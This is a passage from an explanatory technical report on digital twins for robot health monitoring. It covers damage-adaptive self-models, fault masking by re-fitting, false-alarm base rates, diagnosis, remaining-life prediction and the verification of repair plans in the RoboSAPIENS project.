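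Two projects from Columbia University, both published in journals in 2025, come closer to a full twin because they re-train a model of the damaged body. In *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022) gave a robot with 12 leg motors a single camera pointing at the ground. One neural network predicts how the robot will move after each command, and another estimates from the video how it actually moved. When the researchers replaced the right hind leg with one that had a broken end, the robot veered to the right and the predicted and estimated movements differed sharply. The robot then made varied movements for about 30 minutes, collected 7,000 steps of data and re-trained its model. Afterwards the prediction error was lower and the robot could walk forward again, but the researchers don't report its recovered speed, so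 it can't be compared with Cully's.

In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) placed a four-joint arm in front of a fixed camera and trained a network to predict which points in space the arm will occupy for any set of joint angles. To simulate damage from an overload, they replaced one link with a bent one and retrained the network on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 new images. Its predictions became accurate again. A user would also want the damaged arm to perform its tasks, but they tested reaching and obstacle avoidance on the undamaged arm and didn't report how well the bent arm did either.

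### An aircraft twin that responds to damage

Kapteyn and colleagues give the clearest mathematical account of how a damage estimate can lead to a decision. Their twin models a small unmanned aircraft with custom wings of plywood and carbon fibre.

The researchers first calibrated the twin on the real wings in a laboratory. They measured the wings' dimensions, then hung weights of up to 1 kg near the tip and measured how far it bent. Based on these measurements, they made the carbon fibre in the model 0.73% stiffer. Finally, they pulled the tip down by 10 mm, let go, and adjusted the model's masses and damping to match the vibrations.

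During the simulated flight, the twin keeps the calibrated values fixed and estimates only two damage parameters, each the percentage of stiffness lost in one region of the right wing. For each turn, it predicts the damage and then corrects the prediction, as with the offshore motor. It predicts that a gentle turn, which puts twice the aircraft's weight on the wings (2*g*), has a 5% chance of worsening the damage in a region by 20 percentage points. A sharper 3*g* turn is quicker but has a 10% chance. The twin then corrects the prediction with readings from 24 strain gauges, which measure how much the wing's surface stretches.

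For example, suppose the twin is certain that a region has lost 40% of its stiffness, and the aircraft makes a 3*g* turn. The predicted probability that the loss is now 60% is 0.1. If the strain readings are 20 times as likely with a 60% loss as with a 40% loss, the corrected probability is:

$$\frac{0.1\times20}{0.1\times20+0.9\times1}\approx0.69$$

(The factor of 20 is invented.) The twin's estimate is still uncertain after one set of readings, but another similar set would resolve the uncertainty.

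Before the flight, an optimisation program balanced speed against structural strain and produced a rule to fly 3*g* turns until the loss in one region reached 60%, then switch to 2*g*. In the simulation, the aircraft switched within two time steps of when it should have, given the true damage. The twin's estimate of damage in the other region was much less certain, but this hardly mattered because damage there had little effect on the wing's strength.

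The test was easier than it looks, because the simulated strain readings came from the twin's own structural model, with noise added. Kapteyn and colleagues deliberately made the noise and the progress of the damage differ from the twin's assumptions, so the test shows that the twin can tolerate some error in those assumptions. But it could not reveal an error in the structural model, a kind of error they name as a central open challenge. The laboratory tests don't fill this gap, because they used undamaged wings.

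More recent work also relaxes the assumption that the chances of further damage are known and fixed. *Adaptive digital twins for predictive decision-making* (2025) uses Bayesian methods to learn such transition probabilities while the system is running.

### Establishing that the twin is accurate

A twin is accurate for some purpose, under some conditions. An error of 0.2 A in motor current may be acceptable for planning when to charge the battery but too large to reveal early bearing wear. A twin's validity range is the set of conditions under which tests have shown its predictions to be accurate enough for a stated use. For the offshore twin, it might be a dry, level floor, air between 5 and 30 °C and a payload below 10 kg. If the robot drives up a ramp at −5 °C, the software should flag the prediction as untested, even if it looks reasonable.

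It is easy to overstate a model's validity range without noticing. Kapteyn and colleagues say that their calibrated model can accurately simulate the wing under any load. The physics gives this claim some support, but the bending test used only small weights near the tip, whereas a turning aircraft carries its load along the whole wing. Operators of offshore equipment can at least look for guidance in a recommended practice on the qualification and assurance of digital twins from DNV GL, a certification company, which *Digital Twins in Wind Energy* (2023) cites.

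**Held-out measurements.** Engineers should test a twin on data that wasn't used to build it. The Columbia arm team held out 2,000 images, and their model predicted them better than two crude alternatives: picking a training image at random and picking the one with the most similar joint angles. However, the training and test images came from the same sweep of movements, with painted arms against a plain background, so this is a fair test only for new poses in the same room. The offshore operator would do better to hold out all the data from some robots and some months, so that the test includes new machines and new weather. The test should also include motors with known wear, since accuracy on healthy motors is weak evidence of accuracy on worn ones.

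**Uncertainty estimates.** A twin that predicts 4.0 A should also give a range, because a reading of 4.6 A is suspicious if the range is 3.9 to 4.1 A but not if it is 3 to 5 A. If the twin gives 95% intervals, engineers can check them by counting whether about 95 of every 100 new readings fall inside. In the aircraft simulation, the twin assumed sensor noise of 125 microstrain (millionths of the original length) when the true figure was 150, so an interval designed to cover 95% of the noise would cover only about 90%. The size of these errors also determines the safety margins needed when software checks a repair plan.

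**Time lag.** Even a perfect model is wrong if its data are old. When the offshore motor's current jumps to 4.6 A, the temperature rises by about 5 degrees in the first five minutes, so a twin running five minutes late would be about 5 degrees too low. Zhang and colleagues note that frequent updates use communication and computing capacity, while long delays let the model drift. They suggest updating only when a difference is large enough to matter for the simulation's results, and tested this on a network of smart cameras. Learned models can also be slow to run. The walking robot's visual model made about five predictions a second on a powerful graphics processor, but stable walking often requires more than 200 control updates a second, according to Hu and colleagues.

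### When re-fitting hides the fault

The offshore motor shows how a twin can pass all these checks and still miss a worn bearing. Suppose an alarm goes off whenever the residual exceeds 0.3 A. The bearing suddenly gets worse, the current jumps to 4.6 A, and the residual is 0.6 A. But every minute the twin moves its friction value a tenth of the way towards the new reading, so the residual shrinks by a tenth:

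| Minutes of re-fitting | Friction in the twin | Predicted current | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 A | 4.00 A | 0.60 A |
| 7 | 1.31 A | 4.31 A | 0.29 A |
| 30 | 1.57 A | 4.57 A | 0.03 A |
| 60 | 1.60 A | 4.60 A | 0.00 A |

The alarm stops after seven minutes, although nobody has repaired the robot. The twin has been re-fitted and now matches the faulty robot extremely closely. This is called masking, because re-fitting removes the residual that would have revealed the fault.

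Gradual wear is worse, because the alarm may never go off. If friction rises by 0.6 A over 30 days of continuous running, it rises by about 0.000014 A per minute. The twin's friction value follows this change so closely that, apart from sensor noise, the residual never exceeds about 0.00014 A. The only sign of wear is the friction value itself, which has risen from 1.0 A to 1.6 A.

Something similar happened with Columbia's walking robot, although there it was intended. Re-training was complete once the predicted movements matched the measured ones, so the disagreement that had revealed the broken leg had largely disappeared even though the leg was still broken. That's fine for a robot that only needs to keep walking. If the same robot relied on the disagreement to request a repair, it would have to record the fault before re-training, because a neural network has no "leg length" value to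 look up later.

**The monitor can track the parameters as well as the residual.** An alarm set at a friction value of 1.3 A would go off on day 15 of the gradual wear. This is the simplest remedy and requires almost no extra work in a physics-based twin. The threshold still has to be chosen carefully because cold grease also raises friction and can cause false alarms, which are part of the wider problem of fault detection.

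**The software can limit how far parameters move.** If it can't raise the friction parameter above 1.2 A, the parameter reaches that limit on day 10. The residual then grows and passes 0.3 A on day 25. The alarm on friction itself goes off earlier, but the limit works even if nobody is watching the trend. Limiting only the speed of re-fitting is less reliable, because wear slower than that limit still doesn't show up in the residual.

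**One remedy is to keep a copy of the twin that is never re-fitted.** A frozen twin of the healthy motor keeps predicting 4.0 A, so its residual passes 0.3 A on day 15 and stays above that level. Koos and colleagues' robot already does roughly this, comparing its damaged body with an unchanged model of the intact one. The remedy also suits learned twins, which have no friction value to watch. The operator can use the re-fitted twin to control the robot and the frozen one to judge its health.

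**Keep one sensor out of the fitting.** In the cycle described earlier, the temperature reading helped to correct the twin. Suppose the operator withholds it, so that the twin re-fits friction using only the current and then has to predict the temperature unaided:

| Fault | Friction in the twin | Predicted temperature | Measured temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn bearing | 1.6 A | 73 °C | 73 °C |
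| Current sensor reading 0.6 A too high | 1.6 A | 73 °C | 60 °C |
| Salt on the motor housing | 1.0 A | 60 °C | 75 °C |

The operator can use the withheld sensor to tell a real rise in friction from a faulty current sensor, and to detect the salt. The sensor doesn't reveal the worn bearing by itself, because a twin that has correctly learned the extra friction also predicts the extra heat. The operator needs the friction trend or the frozen twin to detect the wear.

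**Re-fitting should be off during tests.** Suppose the robot takes a ten-minute test drive with the worn motor and passes if the residual at the end is below 0.3 A. With re-fitting on, the residual falls from 0.6 A to 0.21 A during the drive, and the robot passes. With re-fitting off, the robot correctly fails.

The aircraft twin avoids some of this trouble by fixing its calibrated values before the flight, so that only the damage parameters can change. This prevents it from treating a weakened wing as one whose carbon fibre was always softer. But it may also treat other changes as damage. If a strain gauge came loose, the twin might record a weaker wing and slow the aircraft down unnecessarily. For an aircraft, that is usually better than missing real damage.

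All these remedies depend on who can change the reference values. If the software can raise its own friction limit, or replace the frozen twin with the latest re-fitted one, the worn motor can become the reference for a healthy one. A new wheel module does need new reference values, but the operator should allow that change only after a confirmed replacement, and not let the twin make it just because the old values no longer fit.

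## Detecting faults and predicting wear

Even if the offshore twin has correctly tracked the worn bearing as its friction value rose from 1.0 A to 1.6 A, replacing the wheel still requires four judgements: that something is abnormal, that this bearing is the cause, that the motor will last a certain number of days, and that the partner robot should swap the module on a particular date. Engineers call the first three anomaly detection, diagnosis and prognosis. Each judgement can fail separately, so a robot can correctly detect that a wheel is behaving abnormally and still discard a good motor.

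### Noticing that something is abnormal

The simplest detector puts a limit on the residual. Engineers record the residual while the robot is healthy, work out its mean μ and standard deviation σ, and set the alarm at:

$$\tau=\mu+k\sigma$$

The multiplier *k* is often 3. If the healthy offshore motor's residual averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 A, the alarm goes off above 0.3 A. A higher *k* gives fewer false alarms but misses more small faults. Re-fitting the twin can shrink the residual below any limit, so the residual should come from the frozen twin. One fixed limit rarely suits every condition. *Design of a Health Monitoring System for a Planetary Exploration Rover* (2024) proposes limits that adapt to the rover's overall health and tests them in simulation.

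Robots also meet conditions that nobody set a limit for. Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-Adaptive Robots with AI-Powered Digital Twins*, built a detector called ODiSAR for this problem. "Out of distribution" means unlike the data that the model learned from. The twin is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and it learns what normal operation looks like. ODiSAR then works as follows:

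1. From recent readings, the network forecasts the robot's next states, such as a ship's speed, rate of turn and roll.
2. A second part of the network tries to reproduce that forecast. It practised on normal forecasts, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unusual one.
3. The software repeats the forecast with random parts of the network switched off. If the results differ widely, the network is uncertain.
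4. The software compares both figures with limits of the μ + *kσ* kind and labels the forecast normal or abnormal, and confident or uncertain.

None of these steps needs later sensor readings, so ODiSAR can raise an alarm before the problem it forecasts occurs, whereas a residual can be computed only after those readings arrive. Isaku and colleagues suggest that an alarm with low uncertainty could trigger adaptation at once, while one with high uncertainty could go to a person.

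The researchers tested it on two simulated robots. One was a ferry in a simulator that also trains ships' captains. It made zigzags, turns and random manoeuvres for 20 minutes each, with stronger wind, waves and currents between minutes 7 and 14. The other was an office robot from PAL Robotics, which drove between waypoints while the researchers added noise to its odometry (its estimate of its own movement) for 80 seconds. They compared the results with those of a detector that used only the forecast error.

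| Robot | Detector | AUROC | Normal data passed when 95% of abnormal data are caught | F1-score for abnormal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | ODiSAR | 97.5% | 95.1% | 94% |
| Ferry | Baseline | 95.4% | 92.7% | 64% |
| Office robot | ODiSAR | 96.5% | 94.4% | 89% |
| Office robot | Baseline | 96.6% | 88.0% | 84% |

AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random abnormal sample above a random normal one. The F1-score combines the share of abnormal samples that the detector caught with the share of its alarms that were correct, at the alarm limits in use. ODiSAR has a much higher F1-score than the baseline, but their AUROC figures are close, and the baseline's is slightly higher on the office robot. Much of ODiSAR's advantage therefore seems to come from better-placed limits, and tuning the baseline carefully might narrow the gap.

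ODiSAR explains an alarm by listing the three robot states with the highest reconstruction error. On the ferry, these often included roll angle and roll rate, which makes sense in wind and waves. The list helps an engineer decide where to look, but it doesn't identify the cause. If an offshore alarm listed the current in one wheel, a worn bearing or a faulty current sensor could explain it equally well.

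The ferry also had no fault. ODiSAR's alarm was a correct response to rough weather. The typical error at this stage is to treat unfamiliar conditions as faults, which would lead a robot to replace working wheels because their grease was cold.

The confidence labels also need work. On the office robot, ODiSAR labelled 51% of the forecasts abnormal, 49% normal and none uncertain, although it detected trouble less well there than on the ferry. Isaku and colleagues suspect that limited training data made it overconfident. They also tried to collect abnormal data from a real robot, but found it difficult and potentially unsafe to disturb its sensors or motors on purpose. They suggest using sandy or oily floors and glass obstacles instead.

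### Why most alarms can be false

When faults are rare, even an excellent detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a check catches 99% of faults, raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy robots, and meets a real fault once in 1,000 checks. In 100,000 checks there are 100 faults, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms on the 99,900 healthy checks. The share of alarms that are real is:

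$$\frac{99}{99+999}\approx9\%$$

These rates fit the hypothetical offshore fleet, in which each of the 100 robots fails once per 1,000 hours. Each day, the fleet would have about 2.4 new faults and hourly checks would produce about 24 false alarms, all of which a person or machine would have to sort out.

ODiSAR's ferry result would be worse under the same conditions. With a 95% detection rate and a 4.9% false alarm rate, only about 2% of alarms would be real. Its F1-score of 94% looks much better because bad weather made up about a third of each test.

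A second, independent test with the same error rates confirms 98 of the 99 real alarms and only 10 of the 999 false ones. This raises the share of alarms that are real from about 9% to about 91%, but the second test also misses one more fault in every 100.

Two tests that rely on the same twin are not independent. The offshore robot could check both the motor's current and its temperature against the twin's predictions, which looks like two tests. But if the twin assumes warm grease, then on a cold morning the extra friction pushes both readings above their predictions. The next table shows what happens when some false alarms have a cause that affects both tests:

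| Share of false alarms with a shared cause | False alarms left after both tests | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 91% |
| 10% | 108 | 48% |
| 50% | 502 | 16% |
| All | 999 | 9% |

Even a 10% overlap removes much of the benefit. Repeating the current test an hour later would remove some random sensor noise, but the grease might still be cold. A better second test would compare the wheel's vibration with earlier recordings of the same wheel, without using the twin. The operator should still measure how often the two tests are wrong together, since a rough floor could distort both.

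### Finding the part at fault

Engineers diagnose a fault by listing the possible causes, working out what the sensors would read under each one, and ruling out those that don't match the actual readings. A digital twin is useful here if it can simulate a faulty robot as well as a healthy one.

*RoboDx* (Dan, 2026) measured how much those simulations help. The study put known faults into the navigation software of a simulated robot, hid the code, and asked four current AI language models to pick the cause from a list. The models saw measurements chosen so that, in the simulator, only the true cause fitted all of them. They named the true cause in only 27 to 38 of 94 tasks. When they were also given the simulator's output for every cause on the list, they were right in 89 to 94. Asking the models to predict that output themselves made no detectable difference.

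This is a good argument for pairing a diagnostic program with a twin instead of having a language model reason from sensor readings alone. But the test was easier than real use, because the list always contained the right answer and the simulator matched the faulty robot exactly. A real twin has errors, and a real motor can fail from a cause that isn't on the list, such as salt.

The typical error in diagnosis is to stop at the first cause that explains the symptoms. In one of Dan's tasks, the robot steered too weakly back towards its route and also lacked a cap on its speed command. The language model Claude Opus 5.5 tested the robot on a long straight, where it reached exactly its rated 0.6 m/s. The model then ruled out the missing cap and diagnosed only the steering fault. But another line of code also limited the speed, so the robot would have reached 0.6 m/s with or without the cap.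 Across 50 tasks with two faults, the model named both in only 10. A procedure that chose measurements at random but had the simulator's output named both in 47.

A test is evidence against a fault only if the twin predicts a different result when the fault is present. The offshore robot's current would return to 4.0 A after a wheel swap whether or not the mounting was cracked, so a normal current can't rule out a crack.

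Engineers can also write down causes and effects by hand. *Symbiotic System of Systems Design for Safe and Resilient Autonomous Robotics* (Mitchell, Blanche and colleagues, 2021) does this for a robot meant to inspect offshore wind farms. The result, called a reliability ontology, is a structured description of the robot's parts and how they affect one another.

Each critical part has a small state machine. A motor, for example, can be in a normal state, such as "working", or in a state that a sensor reports, such as high temperature. The ontology also includes possible states that no sensor has confirmed. Rules specify how a state in one part can cause, imply or prevent a state in another, with a word from "must" down to "could" showing how certain the connection is. With these rules, the software can identify a failure mode from a sensor warning and infer a possible problem in a part that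 has no sensor, such as a wheel.

For the offshore robot, engineers might write that a worn bearing *should* cause high current and a steep ramp *might*. A reading of 4.6 A then flags the bearing as a possible cause, and a supervisor can trace exactly which rule flagged it, which is an advantage over a neural network. However, the ontology can't find a cause that its engineers left out. The words *should* and *might* are also a crude substitute for probabilities, because if two causes each *might* explain a reading, the robot can't choose between them.

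### Estimating how long a part will last

To predict remaining useful life, software needs an indicator of wear, a value at which the part counts as failed, and an assumption about how the indicator will reach that value. In the simple model of the offshore motor, the temperature in 20 °C air settles at 20 + 2.5*I*², where *I* is the current. The motor reaches its 100 °C limit at 5.66 A. Moving the robot takes 3.0 A of that, so the bearing has failed for practical purposes when friction takes the remaining 2.66 A.

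Suppose friction took 1.3 A on day 15 and 1.6 A on day 30. A straight line through those points rises by 0.02 A a day, which leaves:

$$\frac{2.66-1.6}{0.02}\approx53\text{ days}$$

But bearing damage often speeds up. The extra current from friction, above the healthy 1.0 A, rose from 0.3 A to 0.6 A in 15 days. If it keeps doubling every 15 days, the motor has only 22 days left. A straight line and a doubling curve both fit the two readings perfectly. Errors in prognosis typically come from wrong assumptions about the future rather than bad measurements. In 30 °C air, even the straight line gives just 35 days.

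For this reason, a prediction should be a range or a probability distribution. *Prognostic Framework for Robotic Manipulators Operating Under Dynamic Task Severities* (2024) produces a distribution of remaining life for robot arms, takes the median as its prediction and updates it as the arm wears. Its errors shrank as failure approached, which is awkward for an operator who must send spare wheels by boat weeks ahead and so has to rely on the less accurate early predictions.

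Different parts need different indicators. In a motor, friction and vibration indicate the bearing's condition, while temperature matters most for the insulation on the windings. A common rule of thumb is that insulation lasts half as long for every 10 °C rise in temperature. The worn offshore bearing raises the motor's temperature from 60 to 73 °C, so by that rule, leaving it in place would cut the insulation's life by more than half.

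Signs of wear in robot joint gears include friction, vibration and play between the teeth. A gearbox can become too imprecise for its job long before it breaks, so its failure limit depends on the precision the job requires. In *Multi-mode degradation assessment and vibro-acoustic monitoring of harmonic drive for aerospace applications*, Liu, Li and Jiao ran one compact type of gear, the harmonic drive, until it failed and then took it apart. Several kinds of wear interact in these gears, so a single wear curve is hard to trust.

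Battery wear is usually measured by how much charge the battery holds when full. Suppose a 500 watt-hour battery holds only 460 after 400 charges. It has lost 0.1 watt-hours per charge, and at that rate it will reach 400 watt-hours, or 80% of its original capacity, after about 600 more charges. This estimate has the same problems as the bearing estimate, because the decline can steepen near the end and cold weather temporarily lowers capacity. A low battery warning doesn't indicate wear, since a healthy battery can also be empty.

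#### A test on factory robots

Results from real robots are harder to find. One of the better studies, *Geometric Attractor Monitoring* (Bonsergent-Brachet, Read and Abboud, 2026), covers 21 robots from a car-making fleet of about 5,000, with up to three years of data. Only five of the 21 had confirmed mechanical failures.

One method calculates, for each joint, the difference between the torque the controller commanded and the torque the sensors measured. It treats every three successive values as a point in a three-dimensional grid and marks each cell that contains points from the healthy robot. The wear indicator is the share of recent points that fall in unmarked cells. The method takes little computation, needs no examples of failure, and shows which joint has changed.

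The grid scored 0.61 and the neural networks between 0.42 and 0.52 on a scale where 1 means the indicator moves steadily in one direction over time. The networks tended to average the robot's separate movements together, which smoothed out early signs of wear. Giving them longer stretches of data barely helped.

For predicting a failure date, it matters more how consistent the indicator was across robots at the moment of failure. The grid scored 0.54 out of 1 on this measure, the best of the methods tested. By the score's formula, the standard deviation of the final values across robots was about 62% of the average rise. An alarm at one fixed value would therefore go off far too early on some robots and too late on others. Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues warn that five failures make these scores indicative at best, and they don't try to predict a date. Reprogramming a robot for a new task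 also makes its healthy pattern obsolete.

#### Scarce failures and field wear

Real failures are scarce partly because people replace parts before they break and good joints last for years. Causing failures on purpose is slow. *Incipient fault diagnosis for robot manipulators based on evolution of friction characteristics* describes an earlier wear model that required running a robot under high load for months or years until it failed, with separate experiments for each joint. Large fleets should provide more failures to learn from, but Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues found it too expensive to collect and store data from thousands of robots.

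Laboratories shorten wear tests by overloading parts. The life of a ball bearing falls roughly with the cube of its load, so a bearing that should last 400 days wears out in about 50 at double the load. But overloading doesn't speed up corrosion from salt. The test bearing corrodes for 50 days instead of 400, so the data used to train a predictor may contain no examples of the damage that causes most bearing failures offshore.

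Even bearings of the same type can age quite differently. In *Hidden Markov Model-Based Remaining Useful Life Estimation of Rolling Bearings*, Ksoulos, Bourdalos and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor on two bearings run to failure and tested it on a third, whose vibrations and life differed significantly from the others. They call the results "adequate but conservative". A conservative predictor tends to cause parts to be replaced too soon, which wastes modules but is better than a stranded robot. However, one test bearing is too few to estimate how often others would fail earlier than predicted.

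Differences in operating conditions also make predictions less accurate. *Degradation-based residual life prediction under different environments* (2014) compared methods that group components by environment with a benchmark that treats them all alike. The benchmark was less accurate for components operating in the field, and the gap was widest early in their lives, when predictions depend most on past examples.

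The offshore operator could collect its own examples by taking every replaced wheel module ashore. Opening some would show whether the bearings were worn, and running others to failure would show how much life the bearings had left.

### Deciding what to do

The final judgement weighs the other three against the cost of acting. Suppose a wheel module costs £2,000 and lasts 400 days, so another week of use is worth £35. If the wheel fails on a round, recovering the robot by boat costs £10,000. The operator should swap the wheel once its chance of failing in the coming week exceeds 35/10,000, or 0.35%, which is long before failure is nearly certain. This calculation leaves out the risk of the swap itself, which the robot would take needlessly if the bearing were healthy.

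Much of the typical error in fault detection comes from forcing a yes-or-no choice too early. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) labels robots healthy, suspect or faulty. Its planner adds a moderate penalty for using a suspect robot and a very large one for using a faulty robot, so a suspect robot works only when no healthier substitute is available. The offshore operator could give a suspect robot short rounds near its partner until an independent test shows whether it is faulty.

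Mitchell and colleagues tied their ontology to decisions with two thresholds. Past the warning threshold, the robot tells the operator, who can end the mission, and otherwise it carries on. Past the fault threshold, it stops by itself. They tried this with a wheeled Husky robot carrying two arms, in an onshore training centre laid out like an offshore substation. The robot inspected two places, and on its way back the researchers used extra code to simulate three problems:

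| Simulated problem | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| A motor getting hot | Warned the operator and carried on |
| Software using up memory or processing power | Warned the operator and carried on |
| A low battery | Stopped, reported the fault and waited for recovery |

In separate scenarios with no problems or only warnings, the robot finished its mission. The demonstration is decent evidence that a fault message can pass through the ontology, lead to a mission decision and reach the operator. It is weak evidence about diagnosis, because the researchers used problems that matched rules they had already written and reported no rate of missed or wrong diagnoses. The robot is also designed to retreat to a safe, accessible place when failure is near, but in the low-battery scenario it stopped where it was. On an unmanned substation, a stopped robot could block an aisle until a crew arrives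 by boat.

The same problems would be harder to handle if they shared a cause. On an offshore robot, a worn bearing heats the motor and drains the battery faster. If the robot treated these as two separate warnings, it might recharge and return to work with the bearing still worn. The ontology's links between parts are meant to help detect such shared causes.

In a 2021 survey of robots for offshore wind, Mitchell and colleagues found none that could certify its own health during a mission. Later systems have at least narrowed the gap. *AI Space Cortex* (2025) describes software for space exploration that reports in real time which components of a robot arm are healthy, suspect or faulty. Its developers tested it by adding false offsets to the sensors that measure joint angles. To rely on a "healthy" report, a supervisor would also need to know how often the software reports a worn joint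 as healthy, which this kind of test can't measure.

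## Checking a repair plan before it runs

A correct diagnosis can still lead to a bad repair. Suppose the invented offshore robot has correctly diagnosed a worn bearing, and its planning software proposes switching off that motor and driving home to the partner robot on the other three. Those three must do the work of four and drag the unpowered wheel, so they run hotter. If a second motor burns out halfway, the robot may stop somewhere its partner can't reach. The software should detect this risk while the robot is still parked.

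### The legitimate step

The MAPLE-K loop has a "legitimate" step between planning and execution. *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues, 2026) describes this step as verifying and validating a proposed change against the robot's safety requirements. The loop comes from RoboSAPIENS, a European research project with ten partners in eight countries, according to *RoboSAPIENS*, a page from NTNU, the Norwegian university that leads the project's case studies. The project started in January 2024 and lasts 36 months.

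The checking step receives the plan and can use the shared knowledge store, which holds models of the robot and its surroundings. It must determine whether, under stated assumptions, the robot can still safely do everything expected of it. For the drive home, the requirements might be that every motor stays below 100 °C and that the robot arrives before its battery runs out.

In the project's design, the software can run virtual experiments on the digital twin or define real experiments for the robot to carry out. Real experiments need their own safety conditions. In the project's ship case, the vessel has to sail a zigzag to collect data, which is safe only if there is enough clear water around it.

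The legitimate step can reject a plan for being unsafe or performing badly. In the ship case, for example, a new motion model that predicts no better than the old one goes back to the planning step. An approved plan must also pass a separate "trustworthiness checker" next to the robot's controller, in case the assumptions behind the approval were wrong.

The planner may sometimes produce no acceptable plan. The project's designers therefore expect engineers to update the adaptation software by hand after such failures, and also when they add new models of robots or people to the knowledge store. For example, if the offshore planner can't produce a plan for driving on three wheels, the robot can wait for a person, but someone still has to write a new version of the planner that can.

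### The four industrial cases

RoboSAPIENS aims to validate its tools up to technology readiness level 4, according to PAL Robotics' *Project description*. That level means validation in a laboratory, so routine industrial use was never the target. The four cases had reached different points by late 2026:

- **Taking laptops apart (Danish Technological Institute).** A robot arm unsnaps the casing, removes small screws that may be tight or damaged, and gradually peels tape off the screen cable, as *Identifying Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Robotics with Large Language Models* (2025) describes. If a screw won't turn, the robot might plan to change tools or push harder, and the legitimate step would simulate that first. Danish Technological Institute's *Robots with AI-powered eyes give new life to used electronics* mentions demonstrations at Danish companies, including the replacement of laptop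 screens.
- **Mobile robots on a factory floor (PAL Robotics).** Software reschedules a fleet when a robot drops out or something blocks a path, and checks the new schedule in simulation. *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) used an AI model to create simulated test scenarios, some of them intended for the legitimate step. At that time PAL's robot had yet to receive the MAPLE-K loop.
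- **Predicting a ship's motion (NTNU).** The research vessel Gunnerus became five metres longer in 2018, so the accurate model of the old hull no longer fits. Nylænder, Arrieta and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels*, searched for small changes to a route that would make a vessel steer badly and ought to trigger an adaptation. They used three simulated vessels, and the best search method varied from one to another. The project was still implementing the loop.
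- **Working beside people (Fraunhofer IFF).** A robot arm moves quickly when nobody is near and slows down as a person approaches. Fraunhofer IFF's *Reliable, Adaptable Robotics for Industry*, a press release from January 2026, calls the first findings promising but gives no figures. More testing with industry was still to come.

The detector that Isaku and colleagues tested on a simulated ferry and office robot also belongs to this project, but it supports the monitoring and analysis steps. The 2026 study by Sartaj and colleagues covers all four cases, but it is about a tool that helps engineers list uncertainties at the design stage. Sixteen practitioners rated the tool's overall usefulness at 3.75 out of 5 on average.

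These results cover parts of the loop, and many come from simulation. None measures how many bad plans the legitimate step accepts or how many good ones it rejects, and the offshore operator would need to know both before relying on the step.

### Three kinds of check

The simplest check is to run the plan in the twin many times, varying whatever the software is unsure about, such as the slope of the floor. Each run gives detailed results, including the peak temperature of every motor. If all motors stay below 100 °C in 300 randomly varied runs, the operator can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of such runs would overheat. But this result applies only to the simulated motors, and it accounts only for the conditions that somebody chose to vary.

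Model checking searches every state that a formal model can reach, which suits the order of steps in a wheel swap. Suppose four yes-or-no facts describe the swap, giving 16 combinations: whether the brake is on, the wheel is unlocked, the partner is gripping it and the motor has power. The rule is that the wheel must never be unlocked while the brake is off. A model checker could find a sequence in which the robot brakes, the partner unlocks the wheel, and the robot's computer then restarts and releases the brake. A simulation would find this only if it included a restart at that point in the swap.

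RoboSAPIENS engineers use this method at the design stage. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results, they describe a robot's controllers as state machines in a notation called RoboChart, add safety properties and assumptions about the environment, and verify the model using model checking and theorem proving. People are still needed for some of the later steps in turning the model into working software.

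The computation needed for exhaustive search grows quickly, because each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations, and 30 of them give more than a billion. Engineers also have to divide temperature into bands, so a proof about "warm" and "hot" motors depends on where they set the boundary.

Probabilistic verification adds a chance to each step and calculates how likely a bad outcome is. Suppose each attempt at the swap succeeds 90% of the time, jams harmlessly 8% of the time and breaks the mounting 2% of the time, and the partner retries after every jam. The chance of eventually breaking the mounting is:

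$$\frac{0.02}{1-0.08}\approx2.2\%$$

If the operator's limit is 2.5%, the plan passes. If salt raises the chance of a jam to 30%, the result is 2.9% and the plan fails the check. The calculation is exact in both cases, but the result is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it.

| Check | What a pass means | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation in the twin | The plan worked in the runs tried | Untried conditions and errors in the twin |
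| Model checking | No reachable state of the model breaks the rule | Anything that the model leaves out |
| Probabilistic verification | The calculated risk is below the limit | Wrong probabilities and missing kinds of failure |

The three methods work well together. The operator could simulate the heat during the drive, use model checking to verify the swap sequence, and calculate the risk of repeated attempts.

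### A guarantee and its assumptions

*Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) gives a full example of probabilistic verification. An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system's designers intended it to work. The paper's method, SAVE, changes a controller when conditions move outside that domain. SAVE follows the ordinary MAPE-K loop, so the checking happens during analysis and planning, without a separate "legitimate" step.

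The example is a simulated autonomous ship sailing among two types of crewed vessel. SAVE works as follows:

1. **Divide the world into situations.** The simplest version in the paper records whether there are no, few or many vessels of each type nearby, and whether the time to a collision is short or long. That gives 18 possible situations.
2. **Estimate the chances.** Tests before deployment show how often the ship moves from one situation to another or into a failure. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next step depends only on the current situation.
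3. **Calculate the risk.** A program called PRISM works out the chance of failure from each starting situation. The "criticality score" is the amount by which a result misses its requirement. If the required chance of success is 0.96 and the model gives 0.85, the score is 0.11.
4. **Update the chances at sea.** SAVE revises the probabilities with new data and checks the requirements again.
5. **Block the worst situation.** If the ship breaks a requirement, SAVE finds the situation with the highest score and changes the model so that the ship stops there. It then recalculates and, if necessary, blocks another.

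In the tests, blocking a situation meant a crash stop, which is an emergency manoeuvre to avoid a collision. SAVE could block at most four situations. The two requirements covered the next 50 situations:

$$P(\text{too little time to react})<0.99$$

$$P(\text{near collision})<0.95$$

The researchers created 20 variants by randomly changing the probabilities. A ship with a fixed controller broke at least one of the two requirements in every variant, while SAVE found a controller that met both requirements in 14 of the variants.

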